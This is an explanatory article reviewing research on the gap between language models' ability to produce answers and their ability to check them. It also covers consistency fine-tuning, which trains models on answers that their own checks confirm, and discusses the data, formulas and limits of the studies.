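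A *computational* gap arises when finding an answer and checking it take different amounts of work. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a search, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication.

An *aesthetic* gap concerns quality. A model may prefer a stronger model's story to its own without being able to write one as good.

Gaps on factual questions are the easiest to study because the right answer is known and researchers can control which training sentences contain it. Davidson and colleagues define the gap as the difference between a model's accuracy in checking answers and its accuracy in producing them. They supply the proposed answers in their experiments, so the results do not show how often a model rejects its own answers.

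### How models learn and lose a fact

Nobody can say how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They fine-tuned eight models on ten paraphrases of each fact. The models came from four open families, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with one model of 3 to 4 billion parameters and one of 11 to 14 billion from each.

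The training text contained only statements. After each pass through it, the researchers asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to judge proposed cures. They asked for each judgment in two ways, "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?", so that a habit of agreeing would not raise the score above the 50% expected by chance.

Every model learned to check the facts before it could state them. For a while, a model could judge answers with accuracy well above chance but produce almost none of them itself. The gap usually narrowed with more training, although the smaller Phi-4 model never closed it. Training loss, the error that training reduces, can fall steadily throughout, so a developer who tracked only the loss would not see the gap appear or shrink.

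Some of the validator's advantage may come from easy questions. The false statements Davidson and colleagues describe for this experiment pair an invented name with a real one, such as Hoibalbali with malaria. Rejecting such a pair is probably easier than telling the right invented cure from another invented one.

Next, they trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' accuracy at naming the invented answers collapsed, while their accuracy at checking them fell more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and those that had trained longer on the invented facts. Fine-tuning a model for some other purpose can therefore be enough to open a gap between its answers and its checks.

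Finally, they took models that had learned the original answers and trained them on the same sentences with new answers. The models soon gave the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to check, they confirmed both. Davidson and colleagues call this a *multi-verse* state. The new sentences included no denials of the old facts, and real updates seldom include them either. For example, a report about a company's new chief executive may not mention that the previous one has left. In this case the generator is more reliable than the validator. A test of generator-validator consistency would miss the problem, because the model gives the new answer and then confirms it.

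### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

To see whether commercial models follow the same pattern, Davidson and colleagues asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families about events from 2002 to 2024. They chose three kinds of fact with different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 index, NBA game scores, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. To make false versions for the checks, they altered the facts slightly, such as by moving the index by up to 2% or a score by up to ten points.

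With the least coverage, the models could neither answer questions nor check answers. With more coverage, they could check answers but not produce them, and with still more, they could do both. They reached that last stage for earlier years with share prices than with basketball scores, and never fully reached it with lottery numbers.

When asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When asked to check proposed scores, it accepted 80% of true ones and rejected 88% of false ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, and Alice is right. If the model checks both scores and the two checks are independent, it accepts only Alice's in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of cases and only Bob's in 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4%. In the other 27% it accepts both or neither. Checking identifies the right score more often than asking the model for it, but only because someone has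 already suggested the right score.

The table gives averages over the three kinds of fact, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

| Model | Answers correctly | Accepts true statements | Rejects false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gap widens in smaller models, measuring it at 28 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and 39 for Nano. But Nano's checks are right only 39% of the time on average, which is worse than tossing a coin. Its gap is large because it gave no correct answers, and it often declined to answer. None of the models declined a check. Part of the measured gap therefore reflects refusals to answer rather than failures of recall.

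When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, it still answered 45% of questions correctly, but it accepted more true statements (90%) and rejected fewer false ones (61%). The shift was larger in GPT 5.4 Mini, whose acceptance of true statements rose from 71% to 91% while its rejection of false ones fell from 54% to 43%. Such a shift would raise consistency without making any answer truer. The Gemini models did not show it.

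They also looked for the multi-verse state in the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because each question named its week. The wrong song had therefore never been the right answer to that question, and the models may have confused nearby dates.

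An earlier test of Qwen-2 found no gap on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Davidson and colleagues suggest that such facts appear often enough in training data for the model to have learned to answer these questions as well as it checks answers to them.

### When the validator is no better

Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that checking is the easier task. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, news summaries and common-sense questions. In one version of each task, people and models wrote a response, which human raters judged. In the other, people and models chose the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing but worse at choosing.

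The paradox compares models with people. A model can be worse than people at choosing correct responses and still choose them more often than it writes them, so the paradox does not mean that GPT-4 was better at writing correct responses than at choosing them. West and colleagues suggest that the cause is training, which rewards a model for reproducing text and encourages understanding only where it helps the model do that.

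The results also depended heavily on which wrong options the model was given. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it scored 100% if the wrong options were about unrelated subjects and 19% if they were wrong in subtle ways. People did well in both cases. A validator's accuracy therefore depends on which wrong answers it has to reject, and in consistency training those are the model's own mistakes, which are likely to be plausible.

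Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested models on those mistakes. Each model generated several answers to a question, then picked the one it judged best. The researchers compared the accuracy of these picks with that of answers drawn at random from the same set. They ran 14 models on GSM8K, TruthfulQA, the trivia quiz TriviaQA and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended instructions.

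Only two improvements were statistically significant, both on TriviaQA: LLaMA-2 70B rose from 53.2% to 56.4%, and GPT-3.5 from 67.1% to 69.2%. Some models did worse when they chose, such as the chat version of LLaMA-2 13B, which fell from 28.3% to 22.8% on GSM8K. Stronger models tended to gain slightly. GPT-4 rose from 77.4% to 79.1% on TruthfulQA, which could be chance. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not consistently improve results, and having the model score each answer separately made little difference.

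This design leaves little room for improvement. When a model's samples are all right or all wrong, choosing among them can't change the score, and GPT-4 was already right 93.6% of the time on GSM8K. The small gains therefore don't prove that the checks contain little information. But in another test, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong TriviaQA answers with correct answers to other questions, and the models then chose much better than chance. The models had trouble rejecting their own mistakes, even though they could reject answers that did not fit the question.

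Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2 gained 4 to 6 points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA by choosing among their own answers. They had learned largely by filling in missing stretches of text, while the other 14 models had learned to predict the next word. Jiang and colleagues suspect that learning to predict the next word helps models answer more than it helps them check, but they caution that the models also differ in their training data.

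Some failed checks may come from the wording of the task. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 models on pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one test, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. In the other, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical and told it to respond with 1 or 2. The models generally did better on the first test, and the difference tended to be larger in smaller models. Some models answered the question no better than chance, although they assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

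To answer an explicit question, a model must also interpret the instruction, compare the options and reply in the right form. A check such as "Is this answer correct?" probably makes similar demands. Hu and Frank tested base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so the effect may be weaker in chat models. Writing out an answer also makes extra demands. On number puzzles, the same models did better when Hu and Frank compared the probabilities of fixed options than when the models had to write the answer. This difference, too, was smaller in larger models. A gap between a small model's answers and its checks may therefore reflect the two formats as much as any difference in stored information.

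### Answers that a model recognises but does not produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for correct answers that a model ranks highly but almost never gives. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it had not come up, and computed a measure similar to AUROC.

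Gekhman and colleagues compared three kinds of score. Two were the usual generator and validator probabilities, except that the validator score was the probability of replying "True" instead of "Yes". The third came from a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which they trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B for four of the six answers:

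| Answer | Generator | Validator | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

The generator strongly favoured BMW. The validator gave "Volvo Buses" the joint highest score, but it gave every answer in the table a score over 0.9, so a yes-or-no check would have accepted all four. Across all six answers, only the probe ranked both right answers above every wrong one. It therefore ordered all 8 right-wrong pairs correctly, compared with 5 for the validator and 3 for the generator. The generator's scores partly reflect competition between different phrasings of the same answer, but that cannot explain why it ranked BMW first.

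The validator beat the generator for every model and every type of question, which is good evidence of a factual gap. The probe did better still, with an average relative improvement of 40% over the best of the other scores. For 9% of questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. However, the probe was trained on labelled answers, so it is not the model's own check, and no prompt gives a user the same information.

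These missing answers limit what a model can gain from judging its own samples. The models' standard answers were right 21.2% of the time, and picking the sample that the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the samples wherever it was missing, the same procedure was right 32.0% of the time.

### How the gap changes as models improve

As models improve, their checking seems to improve more than their answering. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to screen answers to unsolved questions, so they first tested validators on 500 difficult Humanity's Last Exam questions with known answers. Each model answered the questions, then judged the other models' answers without seeing the key. As models became stronger, accuracy rose faster at judging than at answering, and the pattern was similar on a small second set of questions.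 OpenAI's o3, the strongest in this comparison, answered 20% of the questions correctly but judged answers with 65% accuracy.

The 65% is less impressive than it looks. In a further test on 500 answers from five models, only about 13% were right, so a validator that rejected everything would have been 87% accurate. Nie and colleagues also report what share of right answers each validator accepted and what share of its accepted answers were right. From these figures it is possible to work out how often each one accepted wrong answers when it received only a simple prompt:

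| Validator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average accuracy on right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 89% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 97% | 87% | 55% |
| o3 | 78% | 45% | 67% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini accepted nearly every answer. The stronger o3 could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but only 21% of the answers it accepted were right. The best combination of models and repeated checks raised that share to 40%, but it accepted only a quarter of the right answers.

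With simple prompts, models acting as validators overrated their own answers and those of models from the same developer. A series of checks by o3, including one that inferred the question from the answer, removed most of this bias. Also, o3 answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but judged answers more accurately, so a developer cannot infer how well a model validates answers from how well it generates them.

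### Which side to move

When a validator rejects an answer, training can change either the answer or the check. The better choice depends on how often the generator and the validator are each wrong. Suppose a validator accepts 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The table shows how it judges 1,000 answers from a weak generator and 1,000 from a strong one.

| Generator's accuracy | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Share of rejections that are justified |
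|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 360 | 86% |
| 90% | 135 | 60 | 31% |

The weak generator should change to agree with this validator, because most of the answers the validator rejects are false. But when the same validator rejects an answer from the strong generator, it is usually wrong, so the validator should change instead.

On this reasoning, the generator should move towards the validator on facts the model has only partly learned or can no longer recall after other training, and on problems whose solutions are easy to check. The validator should move towards the generator when a small model can answer questions but struggles with the form of the check. After a factual update, the validator needs to learn to reject the old answer as well as agree with the generator's new one. On facts with almost no coverage, such as old lottery draws, neither is reliable enough to correct the other, and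 the model needs outside information or should decline to answer. A developer needs at least some labelled answers to tell these cases apart.

Dropping disputed answers is safer than reversing them. With the strong generator in the table, the validator accepts 765 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 90% before filtering. Accuracy rises even though most of the answers the validator rejects are right.

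## Training a model on the answers it confirms

A developer who wants to drop disputed answers needs a rule for which answers count as disputed. Li and colleagues defined one for their benchmark and then used it to choose training data.

### Measuring agreement

If the benchmark only counted how often a model confirms its own answers, a validator that always outputs yes would score 100%. Li and colleagues prevent this by adding randomness in one of two ways.

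One way is to vary the request. Half the time, at random, the prompt asks the generator for an incorrect answer instead of a correct one. The validator sees the answer but not the request. Let r be 1 if the prompt asked for a correct answer and −1 if it asked for an incorrect one, and let v be 1 if the validator accepts the answer and −1 if it rejects it. The consistency of the pair is

c = **1**[r = v],

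which is 1 when the verdict matches the request and 0 otherwise. A validator that always says yes now scores about 50%.

The other way is to shuffle the options. For example, the model rewrites a sentence to be funnier, then gets the original and the rewrite in random order as options A and B, and picks the funnier one. The pair is consistent if the model picks the rewrite. A validator that always picks A again scores about 50%.

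Neither version compares answers with the truth. If a model tries to write a wrong answer to 7+8, accidentally writes 15 and then accepts that answer, its verdict is right but the pair counts as inconsistent. When the options are shuffled, a model can count as consistent by preferring one of its wrong answers to another.

The benchmark has six tasks:

- *Arithmetic*: add or subtract numbers of up to five digits. The validator judges whether the result is correct.
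- *Plan arithmetic*: change exactly one number in an expression such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 so that it equals a new target. The validator judges whether the new expression equals the target.
- *Harmful questions*: reply harmlessly to a question such as how to accelerate global warming. The validator judges whether the reply is harmful.
- *Question answering*: write one correct and one misleading answer to a trivia question. The validator picks the correct one.
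- *Style transfer*: rewrite a sentence in a given style. The validator picks the version that fits the style better.
- *Prompt prioritisation*: stay true to a persona even if the task conflicts with it, as when an advocate of gun control has to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment. The validator picks which of two personas is more likely to have written the text.

The first three tasks vary the request and the others shuffle the options. Li and colleagues ran the benchmark in June 2023 on three OpenAI models and on Alpaca-30B, a version of Meta's LLaMA that follows instructions. The scores are percentages of consistent pairs:

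| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 75.6 | 67.7 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | 62.0 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
| Harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Question answering | 95.3 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| Style transfer | 94.3 | 92.6 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Prompt prioritisation | 52.0 | 79.6 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Average | 75.8 | 79.1 | 77.0 | 59.9 |

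These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Alpaca-30B was close to chance on four of the six tasks. The OpenAI models have no score for harmful questions because they gave the same stock reply whatever the question.

GPT-3.5 came first because of prompt prioritisation. It often refused the conflicting task and named its persona in the refusal, which made the persona easy to identify. Without prompt prioritisation, GPT-4 would average 81.8% and GPT-3.5 79.0%.

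Consistency also depends on the form of the check. When Li and colleagues replaced the two-option check in question answering with a true-or-false one, Alpaca-30B's consistency fell from 79.9% to 51.3%. A consistency score therefore applies to a model with a particular pair of prompts.

### Consistency fine-tuning

Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B on its own consistent pairs. The procedure needs questions but no correct answers:

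1. Ask the generator for a correct or an incorrect answer.
2. Ask the validator to check it.
3. Discard the pair if the two disagree.
4. Fine-tune the model on the remaining pairs, including both the answers and the verdicts.
5. Use the fine-tuned model to create a new set of pairs, filter them, and fine-tune the original model on those.

Each round starts again from the original model, but the training set grows because the latest model's answers agree with its own checks more often. Li and colleagues ran three rounds.

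Let x_G and y_G be the generator's prompt and answer, and x_V and y_V the validator's prompt and verdict. Training minimises

L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y_G | x_G) + log p_θ(y_V | x_V)],

where θ stands for the model's weights and E is an average over the pairs that passed the filter. For a pair such as "80167" and "True", the first term makes 80167 a more likely answer to 89541 − 9374, and the second makes "True" a more likely verdict on it. The loss has no term that compares the two halves or penalises a disagreement. Agreement affects training only by deciding which pairs stay in the set.

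The filter keeps a pair only if the validator's verdict matches what the generator was asked for, either a correct answer or an incorrect one. The validator therefore learns to tell which request produced an answer, which amounts to recognising correct answers only if the generator does what the prompt asks. If the generator tries to answer correctly but gets the sum wrong, and the validator accepts it, the wrong answer enters the training set labelled as correct.

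Li and colleagues also tried keeping every pair and labeling each one as consistent or inconsistent. At test time, they gave the model the "consistent" label. Average consistency was 69.1% with this method, compared with 85.9% after one round of filtering.

### What agreement implies about correctness

Suppose the generator is right with probability g, and the validator accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones. Considering only requests for correct answers, the share of accepted answers that are right is

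ga / [ga + (1 − g)b].

For example, if the generator is right 70% of the time and the validator accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, about 90% of the accepted answers are right (0.56/0.62). If the validator accepts 80% of wrong answers too, only 70% of the accepted answers are right (0.56/0.80), the same as without the filter.

The second validator agrees with the generator 80% of the time, compared with 62% for the first, but its verdicts contain no information. So a high rate of agreement doesn't show that agreement is a useful filter.

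Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define *verifier gain* as the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. It is 20 percentage points in the first example and zero in the second. They tested 144 pairings of 12 models, in which one model kept answering until the other accepted an answer or ten attempts had passed. Verifier gain predicted well how much this retrying improved accuracy.

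The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are the original odds, g/(1 − g), multiplied by a/b. This makes it possible to work out how informative Alpaca's filter was from accuracy before and after filtering, which Li and colleagues report for arithmetic:

| Model | Right answers before filtering | Right answers after filtering | Implied a/b |
|---|---|---|---|
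| Alpaca-30B | 66% | 83% | 2.5 |
| Alpaca-7B | 39.3% | 42.7% | 1.15 |

The larger model's filter kept right answers two and a half times as often as wrong ones, while the smaller model's barely distinguished them.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed what happens when a model trains on filtered data of this kind. They consider questions with two possible labels and an unlimited supply of examples. In their simplified setting, the trained model becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below

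p\* = 1 / (1 + b/a),

and perfectly inaccurate if it is above. At p\*, exactly half of the accepted labels are wrong. A validator that accepts 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones can tolerate a generator that is wrong up to 80% of the time. With an uninformative validator the limit is 50%.

This formula gives a maximum tolerable error rate in arithmetic of about 72% for Alpaca-30B, whose actual rate was 34%, and about 54% for Alpaca-7B, whose actual rate was 61%. As the formula predicts, consistency fine-tuning improved the larger model's arithmetic and slightly worsened the smaller one's. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, since a sum has many possible wrong answers. Errors spread across different wrong answers should do less harm than errors that all share one wrong label, so the real limit is probably higher.

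Training a generator on answers that are 90% correct does not by itself make it 90% accurate. If the model writes only one answer per question and the validator rejects it, that question is left out of the training set. The remaining questions may be mostly easy ones that the model already answers correctly. Training on easy sums may help with harder ones because the procedure is the same, but it is less clear why training on the capital of France would help with the capital of Australia.

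### Co-training and independent errors

Li and colleagues compare their method to co-training, an older way of using unlabelled data. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) applied it to examples with two separate "views". The two views of a web page, for example, are the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. Either view alone might be enough to tell whether the page is the home page of a university course.

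Their algorithm started with 12 labelled pages and trained one classifier on each view. In each round, each classifier chose the unlabelled pages it was most confident about and added them, with its own labels, to a shared training set. Both classifiers then trained again. After 30 rounds, the two classifiers combined had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on only the 12 labelled pages. The error rate of the classifier based on page text fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but that of the classifier based on links fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%. The experiment used a single dataset of 1,051 pages from four universities.

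Blum and Mitchell also proved that co-training can work with no labels at all beyond a weak initial classifier. The proof assumes that the two views are independent once the true label is known. In other words, if we already know that a page is a course home page, the words on it tell us nothing more about the words in its links. One classifier's mistakes then look like random noise to the other, and many learning algorithms can learn from noisy labels. The noise must satisfy

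α + β < 1,

where α is the share of positive examples with the wrong label and β is the share of negative ones. If "positive" means a right answer, α is 1 − a and β is b, so the condition becomes a > b, the same one under which filtering helps. In the first example above, α + β is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. In the second it is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and there is nothing to learn.

Independence matters because random mistakes form no pattern for the model to learn. Suppose 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. Training may average out these errors if they are scattered, but if they all give a country's largest city as its capital, the model can learn that rule as easily as a true one.

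If two classifiers have independent views, agreement alone can also show that they are accurate. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester prove in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* that both must be accurate if they agree often enough, unless both have swapped the labels, which a few labelled examples would reveal. With a large sample and 96.5% agreement on each label, for example, each classifier's error rate is at most 0.035/(0.965 − 0.035), or 3.8%, if the labels aren't swapped. Dasgupta and colleagues say that the independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice.

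Even so, agreement can be informative in practice. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) estimated classifiers' accuracy from their agreement and from logical constraints, such as that an item can belong to only one of two classes. On four datasets, the estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy.

A generator and a validator share all their weights, so a factual error encoded in them can affect both. This makes the two much less independent than a web page and the links to it, which usually have different authors.

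### Results on the trained tasks

Li and colleagues compared consistency fine-tuning with self-training, in which Alpaca-30B trained on all its pairs, whether consistent or not. This comparison separates the effect of the filter from that of extra practice. The table averages their results over the six tasks, in percent:

| Alpaca-30B | Consistency | Generator score | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
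| Before training | 65.1 | 63.9 | 79.9 |
| Self-training, no filter | 63.4 | 64.2 | 81.1 |
| Round 1 | 85.9 | 76.4 | 87.2 |
| Round 2 | 93.0 | 77.5 | 88.3 |
| Round 3 | 94.1 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

Self-training without the filter changed little, so the filter produced most of the improvement. Consistency before training was higher than the benchmark's 59.9% because Li and colleagues now let the model write out its working on the two arithmetic tasks. Consistency also rose on styles, subjects and question sets that were not in the training data.

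The paper's reported gains differ between versions and within them. The abstract of the final version, *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), reports that consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and that the generator improved by 16% on average and the validator by 6.3%. The main text gives 14% and 8.5%, while the main text of the 2023 version gives 6.5% for the validator. Based on the results table, which is the same in both versions, the gains work out to 10.0 points for the generator and 8.5 for the validator after the third round, or 13.6 and 8.3 after the second.

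The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the generator's scores:

| Task | Before | Self-training | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 66.8 | 69.1 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| Plan arithmetic | 44.1 | 43.4 | 63.1 | 47.5 |
| Harmful questions | 75.4 | 75.2 | 86.6 | 83.7 |
| Question answering | 66.3 | 68.4 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| Style transfer | 89.2 | 88.4 | 92.2 | 88.4 |
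| Prompt prioritisation | 41.8 | 40.4 | 77.7 | 83.7 |

Prompt prioritisation accounts for 70% of the generator's total gain by round three. GPT-4 scored this task, in which the correct response to a conflicting request was to refuse it, so most of the total gain is in following instructions. The average gain on the other five tasks is 3.6 points.

Question answering is the only task that tests factual knowledge. The generator improved by about one point, and self-training without a filter did slightly better. The validator improved more, from 65.4% to 69.6%. Filtering seems to have helped the generator so little because agreement was only a weak sign that an answer was true. In their 2023 version, Li and colleagues report that consistent answers matched the answer key only 10 percentage points more often than inconsistent ones. Since about 80% of the pairs were consistent, removing the rest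 would raise accuracy by only about two points. In the final version, they report almost the same effect, with the overlap between the model's answers and the answer key rising from 0.39 to 0.41 after filtering.

The check may explain this. The validator had to choose between the model's preferred answer and a misleading one that the model had also written. A model that wrongly gives John as Bruce Willis's real first name may write Bob as the misleading answer and then choose John, which counts as consistent even though both names are wrong.

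With a true-or-false check, training raised consistency only from 51.3% to 54.5%. The generator's score went from 66.3% to 66.0%, and the validator's from 66.1% to 70.1%. The much larger rise in consistency on this task, from 79.9% to 96.4%, therefore depends on having the model compare two of its own answers.

### When consistency rises but accuracy falls

Between the first and third rounds, consistency on arithmetic rose from 82.6% to 96.5%, but the validator's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 82.9%. Consistency naturally rises somewhat when both roles improve, by an amount that can be estimated.

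Suppose the validator is as accurate on the model's own answers as on the test answers, and equally good at recognising right and wrong ones. Before training, the generator was right 66.8% of the time and the validator 74.3%. Of the answers requested as correct, the validator would accept 0.668 × 0.743 + 0.332 × 0.257, or 58%. It would reject 74% of the answers requested as incorrect, if all of those really were incorrect. The average of the two is 66%, close to the measured consistency of 62.9%. The same calculation for later rounds gives:

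| Arithmetic | Generator accuracy | Validator accuracy | Expected consistency | Measured consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8% | 74.3% | 66% | 62.9% |
| Round 1 | 71.5% | 86.9% | 76% | 82.6% |
| Round 2 | 71.7% | 85.4% | 75% | 94.5% |
| Round 3 | 72.7% | 82.9% | 74% | 96.5% |

After the first round, accuracy barely explains the rise in consistency. The trained validator must treat the model's own answers differently from the test answers, and the wrong answers in the test came from a different model, text-davinci-003. One would expect this if the validator had learned to recognise which request produced an answer.

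A rough calculation suggests that the validator confirmed most of the generator's wrong answers. After round three, 3.5% of pairs were inconsistent. Even if all of those came from the half of the requests that asked for a correct answer, they would make up 7% of that half, but the generator got 27.3% of such requests wrong. If the two measurements used similar questions, the validator must have confirmed at least 20 of every 27 wrong answers, or about three-quarters. Classifiers with independent views and the same rate of agreement would have had error rates below 4%.

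In plan arithmetic, the generator's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 47.5% between rounds one and three, while consistency rose from 82.4% to 97.0%. The validator's accuracy hardly changed, at about 96%. One possible cause is that the task is to change exactly one number, but the validator is prompted to check only whether the new expression equals the target. A model that changed two numbers could pass the check and still fail the task.

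Li and colleagues recommend plotting consistency and correctness together, and note that most of the accuracy gains come in the first round. A developer without labels could not see when accuracy improved. Choosing the most consistent model would have meant choosing the one from round three, which had the weakest generator of the three rounds.

### Failures in smaller models

Consistency also rose in the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, but its answers often got worse:

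| Task, Alpaca-7B | Consistency | Generator score | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 50.4 → 86.4 | 39.3 → 36.9 | 53.9 → 62.3 |
| Plan arithmetic | 52.9 → 77.9 | 14.6 → 19.6 | 76.3 → 72.7 |
| Harmful questions | 58.1 → 71.2 | 73.3 → 79.6 | 82.4 → 85.1 |
| Question answering | 68.5 → 75.6 | 62.6 → 50.4 | 59.8 → 75.3 |
| Style transfer | 60.7 → 82.2 | 61.2 → 59.8 | 63.1 → 75.4 |
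| Prompt prioritisation | 58.3 → 64.8 | 46.0 → 50.0 | 84.4 → 90.8 |

In arithmetic, consistency rose by 36 points, but the model still got more than 60% of its answers wrong. On harmful questions, self-training without a filter produced a more accurate validator (89.9%) than self-training with one.

Li and colleagues point out that the average of the generator's and validator's scores rose on every additional task they tried with the small models. In question answering, however, it rose because the validator gained more than 15 points while the generator lost 12. Users mostly see the generator's answers, so the higher average is weak evidence that they get more truthful ones.

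In the 2023 version, Li and colleagues suggest that the small model starts out too inaccurate, so even the pairs that pass the filter are poor. The arithmetic results support this, since 57% of the accepted answers were wrong. It explains the loss in question answering less well, because the accepted answers there were slightly better than the full set. Some of that loss may come from training a model on its own answers, regardless of the filter.

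Li and colleagues later found that the generator and the validator each improve when their filtered answers are much more accurate than their unfiltered ones. This suggests that a developer could first label a few hundred answers, compare accuracy before and after filtering, and train only if the difference is large.

### Stricter checks on newer models

A developer can increase a/b by running several checks and keeping only the answers that pass all of them. Suppose a single check accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so that a/b is 1.5. If five checks were independent, all five would accept 0.9⁵ = 59% of right answers and 0.6⁵ = 8% of wrong ones, which raises a/b to 7.6. With a generator that is right 70% of the time, 95% of the accepted answers would be correct, compared with 78% after one check. But fewer than half of the answers would pass, and repeated checks by one model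 are not independent, because the model may accept the same mistake every time.

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, used this approach to train Qwen3 models, which are open models from Alibaba. For each question, the model wrote up to eight solutions and checked each in three ways, adapted from the checks that Nie and colleagues designed for unsolved questions:

1. Infer the question from the solution and compare it with the original.
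2. Look for errors of fact and logic.
3. Judge whether the answer is correct.

In the strictest version, the model ran each check five times and accepted a solution only if it passed every time. The model then trained on the accepted solutions but not on the verdicts, so training changes the generator without directly teaching the validator to agree. Sampling several solutions also makes a hard question more likely to stay in the training set with a correct answer.

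The training questions had no answer key, although Lee and Liang used labelled benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint. These are the average gains in percentage points on two held-out tests in each subject:

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

The abstract's larger figures for Qwen3-4B, such as 16.7 points in mathematics, are sums of the gains on the two tests. The smallest model's science result is also weaker than it looks. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options, rose from 16.7% to 26.4%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Its score on the other science test fell slightly.

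The filter mattered here too. In coding, training Qwen3-4B on unfiltered solutions made it worse than the original model. In mathematics, checking only whether the solution was correct gave an average gain of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for all three kinds of check. Both versions repeated each check five times, so the difference came from the kinds of check used.

These gains are somewhat surprising, given that Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by models of a different family. More accurate models also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. Qwen3 models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

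The checks may explain the difference. Lu and colleagues used a single check and limited each output to 8,192 tokens, or pieces of text, while Lee and Liang required repeated unanimous checks and allowed 32,768. When Lee and Liang used their full set of checks to choose among Qwen3-4B's answers at test time, without any training, its mathematics scores rose by 6.0 and 8.7 points. So the stricter checks contained information that the model's first answers lacked. Rodriguez and colleagues reran the original, simpler method on newer models, Gemma and Qwen, and got mixed results.

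Lee and Liang warn that their method can still reinforce a model's systematic mistakes and make it more confident in flawed reasoning. Extra checks remove the errors that a model catches some of the time, so a growing share of the errors left in the training set are ones it never catches.

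## Training answer scores and check scores to rank alike

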